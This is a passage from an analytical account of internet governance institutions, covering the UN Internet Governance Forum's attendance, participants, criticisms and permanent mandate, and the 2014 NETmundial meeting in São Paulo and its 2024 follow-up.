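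The advisory group fills much of the programme from an open call. According to CADE's *IGF 2026 extends deadline for session proposals*, people from governments, companies, civil society, universities and the technical community had until 2 August to propose sessions for the 2026 meeting. Organisers expect workshop speakers to differ in region, gender, stakeholder group, age and opinion. Outsiders can propose a subject and run the session themselves, so they have far more control of the agenda than they had at the World Summit.

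This openness makes the programme long. The 2024 meeting in Riyadh had 307 sessions and the 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm had 262. Caeiro and colleagues warn that organisers risk holding too many sessions on topical subjects, some of them overlapping, which leaves people understanding those subjects less well.

A different government hosts the meeting each year and pays much of its cost. Voluntary contributions have paid for most of the secretariat's work, in line with the Tunis Agenda, which told the Secretary-General to draw on resources "from all interested stakeholders". The Netherlands has been a regular donor. This arrangement spared the forum annual arguments over the UN budget but left it dependent on a few governments.

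People in many countries have also set up their own forums on the same model. Caeiro and colleagues counted 162 active national and regional forums in 2023. By December 2025 the UN General Assembly put the number at more than 170, including youth forums, across a majority of member states. The UN did not order their creation, and each one takes time and money to run, so they are good evidence that local organisers value the format. However, a national forum may matter to its participants for domestic reasons that have little to do with the annual meeting.

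### How many people come

At Sharm El Sheikh in 2009, the IGF's organisers issued badges to 1,480 people from 116 countries, not counting conference and host-country staff. Governments sent 416 of them, civil society 277, the technical and academic communities 275, business 243 and intergovernmental organisations 142. The other 127 were journalists. Egyptians made up 18% of the total, and people from elsewhere in Africa made up 14%.

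| Meeting | On site | Online | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 2006 | just over 1,600 | – | – |
| Sharm El Sheikh, 2009 | 1,480 | – | 116 |
| Berlin, 2019 | almost 3,700 | – | over 160 |
| Katowice, 2021 | about 2,800 | 7,600 | over 160 |
| Kyoto, 2023 | over 6,000 | about 3,000 | 178 |
| Riyadh, 2024 | 7,343 | over 2,800 | – |
| Lillestrøm, 2025 | 3,435 | over 6,000 | – |

Attendance has clearly grown, but these figures come from different counts. The online column is the least reliable. For Lillestrøm, the IGF (2025) reported 8,833 registrations and total participation of more than 9,435, so the total must include people who had not registered or people the organisers counted twice. The number of countries is harder to inflate, although one delegate is enough to add a country.

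Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses (2021), in *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism*, a study for the institute Research ICT Africa, examined who took part in the forum between 2006 and 2020. At the time, the chair of the forum's advisory group, Anriette Esterhuysen, had noticed that people calling for a more inclusive forum rarely cited data. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses compared the secretariat's registration records with the forum's annual reports. They found that attendance had risen, that civil society was the largest group in almost every year, and that the proportion of women grew from 30% in 2006 to 42% in 2019. People from the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, had made up only about 5% of participants each year since 2015.

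The participation records were poor. The secretariat's totals differed widely from those in the annual reports, especially for 2010 and 2014. The questions on the registration form had changed over the years, and organisers had sometimes recorded a person's country of birth instead of their country of residence. The UN's security department held the records of who had attended, but the researchers could not get access to them. Even perfect records would not have shown whether a registered person had spoken, listened or spent the week in private meetings.

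Such gaps can make their own figures misleading. They report 179 participants from the least developed countries in 2009, or 8% of the total, which implies about 2,200 people at a meeting that issued 1,480 badges. For 2014 they report 83, or 13%, which implies only about 640 people at the meeting. The 13% share, the highest on record for these countries, may therefore result from missing registrations, and they advised checking it.

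The study also covered four mailing lists that volunteers use for work between annual meetings, on subjects such as cybersecurity and women's access to the internet. Traffic fell over time but rose each year before the annual meeting. Most subscribers wrote rarely or never. Current and former staff, including consultants, sent almost 47% of the messages. The study's summary overstates this by describing staff as the majority of participants, but the lists would have been much quieter without them.

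The study found that, in the records up to 2019, the choice of host changed the regional mix of participants but had little effect on how many came. The finding about numbers has not lasted, since the Riyadh meeting drew more than twice as many people on site as the Lillestrøm meeting six months later.

### What "civil society" covers

Civil society's lead in these statistics depends on who registered under that heading. Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin (2021), in *What is civil society and who represents civil society at the IGF?*, used the published lists of on-site participants from 2006 to 2019. Because the categories changed from year to year, they included everyone listed as civil society or "other" and, for some years, academics and journalists. This gave them about 14,000 entries, which they reduced to 4,632 organisations by removing individuals without an organisation and repeated names.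 They then looked up how each organisation described itself.

The researchers discarded 1,802 of these, or 39%. Of the discarded organisations, 621 were businesses, 183 were government bodies such as police forces and local councils, 165 belonged to the technical community and 44 were intergovernmental. The researchers could not identify the remaining 789, often because a website had disappeared or the organisation had left no trace online. Some of the businesses were misplaced because of the "other" category, but the misplaced government bodies surprised the researchers, since officials had a separate category.

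The 2,830 organisations that remained came from 155 countries. The United States supplied 294 of them, as many as the 95 least represented countries combined. The United States, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom, India and France together accounted for 39%. The United States and the United Kingdom had never hosted the forum, while Greece, the first host, supplied only one organisation in fourteen years. The researchers assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, which can overstate or understate a country's representation. For example, the Bahrain Center for Human Rights counts as Danish.

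The study then sorted the organisations by purpose, allowing each to have more than one. About 76% existed to build or share knowledge, 22% campaigned on a particular problem, 15% coordinated or funded others, and 8% represented a group of internet users such as women, children or people with disabilities. Universities and other academic bodies made up 35% of the total and the press 15%, so half of what the study calls civil society were academic or media organisations.

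This does not make their presence less valuable, but it weakens the claim that a large civil society share means the public is well represented. The study's method also limits what the annual percentages can show. It counted organisations, so a university that sent one person once counts as much as a campaign group that sent ten people every year, and it left out anyone who had not agreed to have their name published.

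### Riyadh and Lillestrøm

The forum met in Riyadh in December 2024 and in Lillestrøm, near Oslo, in June 2025. Both meetings had the same mandate, advisory group and open call, but their participants were very different, according to figures from the IGF (2024) and its Lillestrøm statistics.

| Stakeholder group | Riyadh | Lillestrøm, figures in the text | Lillestrøm, chart of "all participants" |
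|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 48% | 35% | 27% |
| Civil society | 12% | 34% | 32% |
| Private sector | 25% | 14% | 19% |
| Technical community | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Press | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The IGF did not state whom its first set of Lillestrøm figures covers, but it is probably people at the venue. That set puts 63% of participants in the UN's Western group of states, against 50% in the chart, and a meeting in Norway would have a larger share of Westerners in person than online. When the IGF compared the two meetings, it reported that the government share had fallen by 21 points and the private sector's by 6, which fits the chart but not the first set. A third breakdown, by countries' level of development, gives governments 31% and 26% and is hard to reconcile with either.

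The Riyadh figures are also given without a stated base, but the IGF treats them as covering all participants in its own comparison. Riyadh's 48% may therefore cover all participants, while Lillestrøm's 35% covers only those on site. Either way, the fall in the government share and the rise in the civil society share are large.

The choice matters more when percentages are converted to headcounts. If the Riyadh figures and the first Lillestrøm set both describe people on site, officials fell from about 3,500 to 1,200, while civil society grew only from about 900 to 1,200. Most of the change in the percentages would then come from the drop in officials. If the Riyadh figures and the chart both include online participants, officials fell from about 4,900 to 2,500 and civil society rose from about 1,200 to 3,000.

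Saudi Arabia heads the list of countries represented on site in Riyadh. Half of all participants there came from the UN's Asia-Pacific group, which includes Saudi Arabia, and 64% were attending for the first time, compared with 36% in Lillestrøm. Kyoto was also a large meeting in the Asia-Pacific region, with more than 6,000 people on site, but the IGF's figures imply a government share of about 16% there, and business was the largest group. The most likely explanation for Riyadh's higher government share is that the host government filled places with its own officials, though the statistics do not record how many Saudis attended or who sent them.

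Several other things changed between the two meetings. Lillestrøm was cheaper to reach for the many organisations with headquarters in Europe. Online participation more than doubled. The number of workshops fell from 91 to 52, perhaps because organisers had only six months to prepare. The General Assembly was due to decide the forum's future in December 2025, and its resolution drew on the Lillestrøm meeting, so campaigners had a stronger reason than usual to be there. Some may have avoided Riyadh because of how Saudi Arabia treats its critics. Comparing two meetings cannot separate these causes, but none involves a change in the forum's rules.

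Open registration therefore does not guarantee a balanced meeting. The balance depends on who can travel, who wants to, and how many people the host can bring. The same mix of participants can trouble some people and reassure others. In 2019 the Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation complained that too few governments took part, especially from small and developing countries. For anyone who shared that concern, Riyadh was in one respect an improvement, but the proportion of women was 31% there, compared with 46% in Lillestrøm.

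### Whether a forum that decides nothing matters

The oldest complaint about the forum is that it is a talking shop, where no government or company has to respond to the people who attend. The critics include governments that wanted international control of the internet and campaigners who wanted companies held to account. They can point out that the forum's mandate allows it to make recommendations. Even a study by Caeiro and colleagues that supports the forum found that other institutions too often fail to examine its results properly.

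In 2012 a working group of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which follows up the World Summit, made 15 recommendations for improving the forum. In response to demands for more results, the group wanted organisers to set policy questions in advance and publish where opinions on them converged and differed. It did not propose that participants negotiate a text. It also wanted more people from developing countries in the meeting and its preparation, with funding for those who could not afford to come, better online access, translation, and special sessions for government representatives.

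The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, judged that the forum had mostly kept to its mandate. Its view appears in the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Questionnaire on improvements to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF)*, a compilation of views sent to the working group. In 2015 the General Assembly called for the group's proposed improvements to be carried out. Caeiro and colleagues were still recommending better ways of capturing discussions in 2024. In 2025 the General Assembly credited the forum with "successful steps".

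The forum's defenders reply that a binding text would drive people away or silence them. *IGF Delegation Readings* (2021) says participants can raise an issue "without concern that a decision may be taken against their interests". A technical specialist from the Asia-Pacific region told Caeiro and colleagues that even government representatives speak more freely, with nobody "hedging our words". Another said that national delegations arrive "with their guard down".

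The attendance lists give this reply some support. The United States and China were among the countries with the most people on site at both Riyadh and Lillestrøm, and Russia was among them at Riyadh. These governments disagree deeply about who should run the internet. But governments risk little by attending a meeting that cannot hurt them, and negotiating a text can also bring opponents together, as it may have done at Tunis, because those who stay away lose their say in it.

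The lack of a negotiated text has a clearer effect on people who do not represent governments. Governments could shut observers out of the drafting at the World Summit and at its 2025 review. The forum has no drafting stage, so campaigners have the same right to attend on the last day as on the first. If governments began to negotiate there, they would probably also ask who was entitled to take part.

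Companies also benefit from the forum. A private sector interviewee from Latin America called it a good "containment box", because companies could discuss content moderation or data flows there before regulators took up those issues. A regulator might welcome this early and open debate, while a critic of corporate influence might see it as a way of delaying regulation.

Caeiro and colleagues tried to show that talk at the forum leads to action elsewhere. They interviewed 48 people, 58% of them from the Global South, and used text-analysis software on about 1,500 documents. Of the interviewees, 93% rated renewal of the forum's mandate at least four out of five, and 70% gave a rating that high when asked whether the forum had produced relevant policy results for their region or group. But the researchers had chosen people who had attended at least two meetings or had long held leading roles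 in internet governance, many of them in the forum itself. The interviews therefore help explain why committed participants return but offer little evidence of why others stopped coming.

Their most concrete example is the growth of internet exchange points in Africa, from about 12 in 2007 to 53 in 2023. Local networks use these points to swap traffic directly instead of sending it through another continent, which makes connections faster and cheaper. Engineers, regulators and funders met at the forum and its African offshoots, and the study calls the forum a key driver of this growth. The forum may well have helped, but internet use in Africa was rising rapidly over the same years, and the study cannot show how many exchange points would have opened without it.

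Other examples rest on a sequence of events or on a participant's memory. Several Brazilian members of parliament attended the 2019 meeting in Berlin, and one of them wrote a draft law on disinformation a year later. A civil society interviewee remembered these politicians inviting experts they had met in Berlin to help with the drafting, so the evidence for this case is stronger than for most. Another interviewee credited the Berlin meeting with shaping the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to act against terrorist content online. Governments had launched the Call six months earlier, so the meeting could only have influenced its later development. The study also argues that years of discussion at the forum softened opinions on American oversight of ICANN before the formal proposals to end it, which is plausible but hard to test.

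### What permanence changes

For its first twenty years the forum depended on temporary mandates. The Tunis Agenda asked for a decision on the forum's future within five years, and the General Assembly extended the mandate by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015. Each renewal let governments end the forum or bargain over its form. At a session in Lillestrøm, Allison O'Beirne, a Canadian official, argued that a permanent mandate would allow more strategic, long-term planning (Digital Watch, *WS #173 Action Oriented Solutions to Strengthen the IGF*, 2025).

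The General Assembly made the forum permanent in its December 2025 review. It also asked the forum to report its results to relevant UN bodies, and asked those bodies to take them into account. This is the nearest governments have come to answering the complaint that the forum is a talking shop. More officials may now read the forum's reports, but nobody has to act on them. The forum still cannot make binding decisions, and the Secretary-General still convenes it.

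The resolution made the forum permanent without setting a budget for it. It promised the secretariat "appropriate staffing and resources", but "in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures", which leaves the amount to later decisions by governments. It also invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the Assembly's 2025–2026 session. According to heise online's *Internet Governance*, nobody had settled how much the UN would pay from its own budget when the resolution passed, and Germany announced a voluntary contribution of one million euros. In January 2026 the IGF's secretariat (2026) still presented its annual progress report as that of a "project to support" the forum.

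The timing was poor because the General Assembly's $3.45 billion budget for 2026 abolished nearly 2,900 posts (United Nations University, 2026). Its permanent mandate gives the forum a better claim to regular budget money than it had while awaiting renewal, but it must now compete with every other permanent body. That money would make the forum less dependent on a few donors, but it would also give governments, which alone decide the UN's budget, a new way to influence a meeting they are supposed to share with others.

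Some participants already see harm from austerity. CircleID's *The First Casualty* argues that cuts to the accessibility budget before the next annual meeting exclude people with disabilities and so weaken the forum's legitimacy. A speaker in a discussion after the review, whose statement the IGF published, welcomed the permanent mandate but cited the cancellation of RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, as a warning of how quickly such meetings can disappear.

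The next meeting, the first since the forum became permanent, will take place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. Its theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility" (APC, 2026). The programme the IGF (2026) published on 5 December lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms, more than at Riyadh or Lillestrøm.

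## NETmundial in São Paulo, 2014

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed the agency's mass surveillance of digital communications. Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt (2016), in *Extracting lessons from NETmundial*, name his disclosures as the main reason for the São Paulo meeting. The documents he leaked showed that the NSA had obtained the content of calls, emails and messages on President Dilma Rousseff's mobile phone and had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. In September 2013 Rousseff criticised mass surveillance at the UN General Assembly and called for a framework for governing the internet that would guarantee privacy, freedom of speech and net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike.

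The NSA's spying had little to do with the coordination of internet names. The agency did not need the root zone file to read a president's messages, and moving ICANN to Geneva would not have stopped it. But the disclosures made it harder to defend any American privilege over the internet, and they gave the technical organisations reason to distance themselves from Washington. On 7 October 2013 ICANN and its sister bodies issued a statement in Montevideo against pervasive surveillance. ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, visited Rousseff that month, and Brazil then announced a global meeting on the future of internet governance, held on 23 and 24 April 2014.

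### Whose meeting it was

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), a national body with 10 government and 11 non-government members, organised NETmundial with 1net, a coalition that had existed only since the IGF's October 2013 meeting in Bali. No UN resolution had called for NETmundial. CGI.br and the technical organisations, including ICANN, paid for it. The Brazilian government and the technical organisations decided between them which committees to create and how to fill them.

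Brazil therefore supplied much of the meeting's authority. It was a democracy and a victim of the surveillance, and its own steering committee already gave non-governmental members a majority. It was also trusted by both sides of the old argument over multilateral and multistakeholder governance. Ermert (2014) reports in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than "Rough Consensus"* that Rousseff told the opening session she saw no opposition between the two.

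ICANN's part is harder to defend, because the meeting was to discuss ICANN's future. ICANN helped pay for the meeting and co-chaired its logistics committee, and its chief executive was among the co-chairs. This conflict of interest would have caused more trouble if the United States had not announced in March 2014 that it planned to give up its oversight of ICANN's work on names and addresses.

The committees, as Brown and colleagues describe them, had overlapping tasks and different routes to membership.

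| Body | Members and who chose them | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Board of chairs | Virgílio Almeida, the Brazilian chair, and four co-chairs whom he appointed, one each for civil society, business, academia and the technical community | Final decisions on organisation |
| High-level committee | Brazil's communications minister, 12 governments that his ministry invited, 2 officials whom the UN Secretary-General appointed, and 12 people whom 1net nominated | Political support and review of the text |
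| Executive committee | 8 Brazilians from CGI.br, 8 people from 1net, 1 UN official, and later 2 "special members" from Egypt's government and the European Commission | Programme, registration and first draft |
| Council of governmental advisors | Any government, with China, Portugal and Australia as co-chairs | Passing on governments' proposals |

Few people knew how the non-governmental members had got their seats. In a survey that Brown and colleagues ran after the meeting, most respondents said they had taken no part in choosing their own group's representatives. The appointment of one co-chair with no record in internet governance caused a dispute, and nobody clearly justified adding the two special members.

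The choice of governments mattered more. The United States, France, Germany, India and Argentina had seats on the high-level committee, while Russia, China and Cuba did not. China co-chaired the advisory council, but this gave it little influence because the council met only once, the day before the conference opened.

### How the text was made

Between 14 February and 8 March 2014, anyone could submit a paper through a web form. NETmundial (2014) counted 188 contributions from 46 countries in its closing press release. The meeting had two agenda items: principles for internet governance and a roadmap for its institutions. The principles were the subject of 65 contributions, the roadmap of 69, and both of 54. Of the 188, 31 came from the United States and 16 from Brazil.

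The executive committee turned the papers into a draft. It favoured issues that many contributors had raised, and it included a paragraph only if its own members agreed on it and expected the full meeting to agree too. These rules, which the committee never published, encouraged cautious wording. In a survey, 47% of respondents did not know who had written the first draft.

The draft went online nine days before the conference. From 15 to 21 April, 280 contributors attached 1,370 comments to particular paragraphs. The secretariat summarised the comments that gave a reason for the proposed change and published the summary on 22 April, leaving the executive committee one day to read it. The committee did not write a second draft, so the online comments and the speeches in São Paulo fed into the text at the same time.

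Only eight hours of the two days went to debating the text. Ceremonies and panels took up the rest, and governments had 26 of the 31 speaking slots at the opening. For the working sessions, the organisers set up four microphones: one for civil society, one for business, one for the technical and academic communities, and one for governments and international organisations. Speakers queued behind their own group's microphone, the groups took turns, and a timer limited everyone to two minutes. Remote participants, some gathered at 33 hubs in 23 countries, also had a turn in each rotation. Government officials had no priority or extra time under these rules, whereas in most UN meetings governments speak first and for longer.

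Speaking slots got shorter as time ran short. One interviewee thought this hurt civil society, whose speakers had less practice at being brief, but a session chair remembered governments having the most trouble.

After each day's debate, two drafting groups, one for the principles and one for the roadmap, revised the text on a screen in front of observers. Only the session chairs and their advisers could speak, and one adviser in each group came from the Brazilian government. However, one of the advisers soon began consulting observers from his own stakeholder group, so the chairs allowed consultation with the other groups too. Malcolm, the critic of loose uses of "multistakeholder", wrote that industry lobbyists could still dictate wording at this stage, but he thought it important that everyone could see them do it, unlike in the closed Trans-Pacific Partnership trade talks.

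The high-level committee met on 24 April to review the result before the closing session. Observers could watch this meeting too, but its members changed the substance of several passages. ICANN secured weaker wording on separating its policy work from its technical operations. The United States had some text on mass surveillance deleted, France changed a clause on the liability of internet companies, and Brazil asked for a reference to stakeholders' "respective roles and responsibilities".

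Brazil's request concerned the field's oldest dispute, over whether states should have a special role. The April draft had used this phrase, which comes from the Tunis summit, to define multistakeholder governance. The final definition says instead that roles should be interpreted "in a flexible manner", but the final text added the Tunis phrase to the start of the roadmap. Governments that wanted a special role for states and campaigners who wanted equality could therefore each cite a sentence that supported their position.

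### How many people came, and from where

The official counts differ. The press release gives 1,480 participants from 97 countries, including remote ones, while Brown and colleagues give 1,229, also from 97 countries. Almeida mentioned more than 900 in his speech on the last day, according to the transcript of NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014). These totals may differ only in whom they include. The figures for each group's share are harder to reconcile, because Almeida gave both sets, two months apart.

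| Stakeholder group | Closing session, April 2014 | Presentation to ICANN, June 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 19% | 38.5% |
| Civil society | 23% | 18.1% |
| Private sector | 20% | 14.4% |
| Technical community | 10% | 12.4% |
| Academia | 10% | 9.8% |
| Other | – | 6.8% |

The June figures add up to 100% and the April ones to only 82%, so the June set is probably more reliable. It shows governments as by far the largest group and implies about 470 officials. But the organisers' rule allowed each country three government representatives if it sent a minister and two if it did not, or at most 291 for 97 countries. Either the organisers relaxed the rule or Brazil's own officials made up much of the difference. These proportions mattered less than they would have at an ordinary conference because the queues were separate and all the officials had to share one microphone.

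Poorer countries were less well represented. Of the 19 countries with the most participants after Brazil and the United States, nine were in the UN's Western group and one was in Africa. The secretariat set up a travel fund about three weeks before the meeting, but by then many applicants had found other funding or given up.

### Three disputed passages

**Mass surveillance.** The April draft that NETmundial (2014) opened to public comment said that mass and arbitrary surveillance undermined trust in the internet, and that states should conduct surveillance, "including mass surveillance", in line with their human rights obligations. Campaigners hoped it would go much further and cite principles written by NGOs, under which any surveillance must be necessary and proportionate. Ermert (2014), in *World internet cup in Brazil*, reports that the British and American governments tried to water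 the passage down. Britain argued that international human rights law did not refer to "mass surveillance".

The final statement (NETmundial, 2014) keeps the sentence about trust. The rule that follows now covers only the "collection and processing of personal data by state and non-state actors", which removes the words "surveillance" and "interception" and brings in companies. This fits the account of the American deletion, although we cannot tell from the two versions at which stage each word was removed.

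The statement also became stronger on surveillance. Its principles ask for a review of surveillance laws and practices, including those on mass surveillance, to protect privacy, a request that was not in the April draft. The wording closely follows a privacy resolution that Brazil and Germany had taken through the UN General Assembly in December 2013, so governments had already accepted it elsewhere. The statement also names the UN Human Rights Council as a place for further discussion. The United States had tried to keep the council out because it considered it unsuitable, as it was not a multistakeholder body.

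Although the NSA's bugging of Brazil's president prompted NETmundial, the meeting's final text never mentions the agency. It refers to the United States only to welcome the country's plan to give up its oversight role.

Rousseff had asked for net neutrality in September 2013, and Brazil's legislature had just made it law when the delegates arrived. The April draft did not use the term but called for "equal technical treatment of all protocols and data". In the hall, many company representatives, including some from Microsoft, AT&T and Cisco, argued on behalf of the International Chamber of Commerce for leaving the principle out because countries differed too much on it. The final text drops the phrase about equal treatment and lists net neutrality as a point for later discussion.

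The text that the audience heard in the closing session contained only the words "net neutrality" on that subject. The next day the secretariat added several sentences saying that views had diverged and recommending further debate at the IGF. The secretariat explained that the high-level committee had already approved these sentences, but there had been no time to insert them before the ceremony. That may well be true, but the participants had adopted a slightly different document from the one the organisers published.

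**Liability of intermediaries.** Intermediaries, such as internet providers and social networks, carry or host other people's material. If the law holds them responsible for everything their users post, they have a strong reason to remove anything doubtful. The April draft had no clause on intermediary liability. A later version said it was essential to protect intermediaries "from liability for the actions of their users", within the limits of the law, so that people could exercise their rights to information.

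The final clause no longer mentions those rights. It says that limits on liability should promote economic growth, innovation, creativity and the free flow of information, and it encourages all stakeholders to cooperate to "address and deter illegal activity, consistent with fair process". France and representatives of 21st Century Fox and the Motion Picture Association supported this change. Campaigners had wanted a clause on liability to protect those rights, but they read the final text as a request to help enforce copyright.

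### The objections

After two of the session's organisers read the text aloud, Almeida proposed that the meeting accept it by acclamation, and the audience stood and cheered. He let the people who had asked to object speak only afterwards.

The Russian delegate complained that a specially formed committee had made all the decisions, and that nobody had explained how its members were chosen or how they had picked which comments to use. He said they had also changed the rules during the event and ignored Russia's suggestions. On substance, he objected that the text eroded sovereignty and confirmed the power of countries that host the internet's main nodes to collect information from everyone else. He said Russia would not consider implementing it and proposed replacing it with a report by the organising committee. His minister had already argued at the meeting for giving internet policy to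 the UN or the ITU.

Cuba regretted that the text did not recognise the UN Charter, the agreements of the World Summit, states' responsibility for public policy or the right to development. Cuba was partly wrong, since the final text cites the Tunis Agenda twice and states that all people have a right to development. But it does not mention the Charter, and Cuba's main point was that these discussions belonged at the United Nations.

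India's objection was the most awkward for the organisers, because India sat on the high-level committee and had sent detailed amendments. Its ambassador said that the revised draft had reached his delegation only "a little while ago" and contained new elements with far-reaching consequences, so he would have to consult government and non-government bodies at home before he could accept it. He also regretted that the draft had no commitment to make the institutions that manage the internet more international. India, which had argued in the working groups for a chair's summary instead of such a document, did not want to block it but could not associate itself with many of its recommendations.

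This was typical of India, which has moved between the two camps. In 2011 it proposed a UN committee of 50 governments to oversee internet policy. In June 2015, fourteen months after São Paulo, its communications minister told an ICANN meeting that India supported the multistakeholder approach. At the 2025 review of the World Summit, it criticised the text but joined the consensus. Because India was willing to be persuaded, its opinion of a forum is more informative than that of Russia or the United States, whose opinions usually follow from the forum's type. India praised the São Paulo experiment but complained about time.

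The last objector was Niels ten Oever of the free expression group Article 19, who spoke for several civil society organisations. He was disappointed that the document omitted net neutrality and, in his view, condemned mass surveillance too weakly, and he warned that its clause on intermediaries lacked due process safeguards. He thought the document had not moved far enough beyond the status quo. Stephanie Perrin, a civil society member of the high-level committee, endorsed his criticisms but told the hosts that civil society was "not going to quit".

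Business and government representatives then praised the text. The French delegate, David Martinon, first called it "just not an unacceptable document", then decided it was very good.

### Was it rough consensus?

Rough consensus requires broad support and a fair hearing for objections. Support was broad, with objections from three governments out of 97 countries. The European Commission's *Global conference delivers momentum for reform of how internet is run* (2014) presented the acclamation as proof that a global multistakeholder process could produce concrete results. ETNO (2014), the association of Europe's large telecom operators, also welcomed the result.

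But an acclamation does not show who stayed silent. China and Saudi Arabia had argued beside Russia for state sovereignty, and neither objected at the end. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency with authority over the root, claimed the support of "dozens of governments from every continent" in its *Official Statement USG Delegation NETmundial*, considerably fewer than all the governments present.

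The objectors got a worse hearing, because they spoke after the meeting had adopted the text and nobody answered them. India's complaint about time was reasonable, since officials usually need instructions from their capitals before they accept a document. Participants agreed with it, as 58% of those who answered the survey would have liked a second round of public comment on the final text. Among respondents, 55% thought rough consensus was the right method. The drafting had been transparent according to 42%, while 35% disagreed, and only 27% thought the drafting committees had represented the groups equally.

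These percentages come from 167 usable answers. Brown and colleagues call this about 27% of participants, but 167 is under 14% of the 1,229 people they count elsewhere. Officials made up 11% of the respondents, so the survey measures the opinion of the people most likely to favour such a meeting. The study came from the Association for Progressive Communications, which had taken part in the meeting, and one of its researchers had sat on the executive committee, so the study's criticisms are more convincing than its praise.

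The Just Net Coalition objected to giving corporations equal status, a more basic complaint that a better timetable would not have resolved. One person Brown and colleagues interviewed made a similar point, that decisions by consensus give powerful companies a veto. The dispute over net neutrality supports this. The host government and civil society wanted the principle in the text, but the companies said there was no consensus, and their disagreement was enough to prevent one.

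But the argument does not explain everything. Russia also refused to agree, and the text went ahead without it. Whether an objection counted depended partly on who judged it, and the committee that made the final changes included American, French, ICANN and business representatives. India was also on the committee and did not get its way, so a seat helped but did not guarantee a result.

Brown and colleagues also tried to measure influence by comparing the wording of 181 contributions with the final text. Governments' contributions were on average the closest, which matches survey respondents' impression that governments had done best. The three closest individual contributions came from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, and the governments of Poland and Argentina. Similar wording may mean that a contributor persuaded the drafters or only guessed what would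 be acceptable.

Most participants valued the procedure more than the text. CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014) judged that the text fell short of the "Magna Carta for the Internet" that Tim Berners-Lee had called for at the opening. But several of the statement's requests were met, including a longer mandate for the IGF, granted in 2015. The IGF borrowed the separate microphones for a session that year, and its working groups used the same commenting software, although the forum still does not negotiate texts. By late 2016 several UN documents had cited the statement, but Brown and colleagues found little effort to carry out its roadmap.

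### The NETmundial Initiative

Later in 2014, ICANN, CGI.br and the World Economic Forum, which is best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, reused the name for a new body, the NETmundial Initiative. They presented it as a permanent platform for putting the São Paulo principles into practice. They planned a 25-member council, with 20 seats for people from different regions and stakeholder groups and five permanent seats. Three of the permanent seats were for the founders, and the other two were for the technical organisations and the IGF's advisory group.

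The Internet Society declined to join in November 2014. Its board did not think the founders were forming the council in the open, bottom-up way that internet bodies expected of one another. The Just Net Coalition also refused, chiefly because of the World Economic Forum, which it regarded as a club of large corporations.

The April meeting also had unelected organisers who chose many of the committee members, yet the Internet Society's chief executive sat on its high-level committee. Several things may explain the difference. NETmundial dissolved after two days, while a council with permanent seats could have gone on claiming to speak for everyone. Brazil's government had invited people to discuss a shared grievance, whereas ICANN and a business forum were offering places in a body they had already designed. Participants in April could also edit the result, but in the autumn the founders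 asked people to join first and settle the purpose later. The initiative wound down in 2016 without becoming the standing body its founders wanted.

### NETmundial+10 and the São Paulo guidelines

CGI.br held a follow-up, NETmundial+10, on 29 and 30 April 2024. The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the future of digital governance* (2024) described it as a contribution to the UN negotiations due over the following year. The NETmundial+10 statement (2024) draws on 154 written contributions and on discussion among more than 700 people, in person and online. Both figures are lower than in 2014.

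The participants reaffirmed, without reopening, the ten principles that the 2014 meeting had adopted for the conduct of internet governance. They complained that too many processes still failed to apply these principles, and wrote the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, a set of 13 guidelines and 12 steps, to explain how to do so. Under the guidelines, organisers should take account of differences in power, give weaker participants information and resources, treat groups fairly, and have a way of resolving conflicts. The steps run from defining the issue and finding everyone it affects to monitoring the result.

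Organisers should consult the wider community on a draft, then publish how they treated each input and why. Russia complained in 2014 that nobody had told it this. Organisers should also submit the final text to the community and give it some way to react if the text goes against its interests. India and most survey respondents had wanted a second look of this kind.

The guidelines are also meant as a test for processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name". But the test has gaps. The statement acknowledges that the division of roles between stakeholder groups is still contentious, and it leaves open who decides when two groups cannot agree. It calls the guidelines a living document and proposes that the IGF maintain them and develop ways to measure whether anyone follows them.

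Supporters spent the next year promoting the guidelines. At a workshop in May 2025, Kleinwächter presented them as the latest stage of an argument that began at the World Summit and had moved from who should lead, to principles, to procedure (Digital Watch, *Workshop 11*, 2025). At the 2025 IGF, CGI.br launched an edition of the statement in Portuguese and the six official UN languages (IGF, 2025).

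The guidelines' main test was the 2025 review of the World Summit. The United Nations' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025), published in August, did not mention them in its section on internet governance, though it did include a promise to "reject models of state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". The United Nations' *WSIS+20 Rev4* (2025), dated 13 December, no longer contained that promise but included a paragraph in which governments "take note of" the guidelines as a contribution to strengthening internet governance through inclusive participation, balanced representation and openness. The UN General Assembly adopted that paragraph unchanged four days later.

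"Take note" is among the most neutral phrases in UN drafting and commits nobody to anything. Two paragraphs later, the same governments "applaud" the IGF. They did not act on the proposal to make the IGF the guidelines' caretaker. CircleID's essay on the review still calls the paragraph a small but important step, because all 193 member states have now acknowledged a standard for judging how multistakeholder a process is. Afnic, which runs the French domain name registry, counted the reference among the foundations for better cooperation. Campaigners may find the standard useful to quote to governments, although a government can reply that it only took note of it.

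NETmundial+10 had mixed success with its other requests to the UN. It asked for at least ten more years for the IGF, and the forum became permanent. It also urged negotiators of the Global Digital Compact to strengthen existing bodies instead of creating new ones, and proposed the IGF as the place to follow up on the compact. Governments adopted the compact in September 2024 and later created two new bodies under it, a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

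## China's World Internet Conference since 2014

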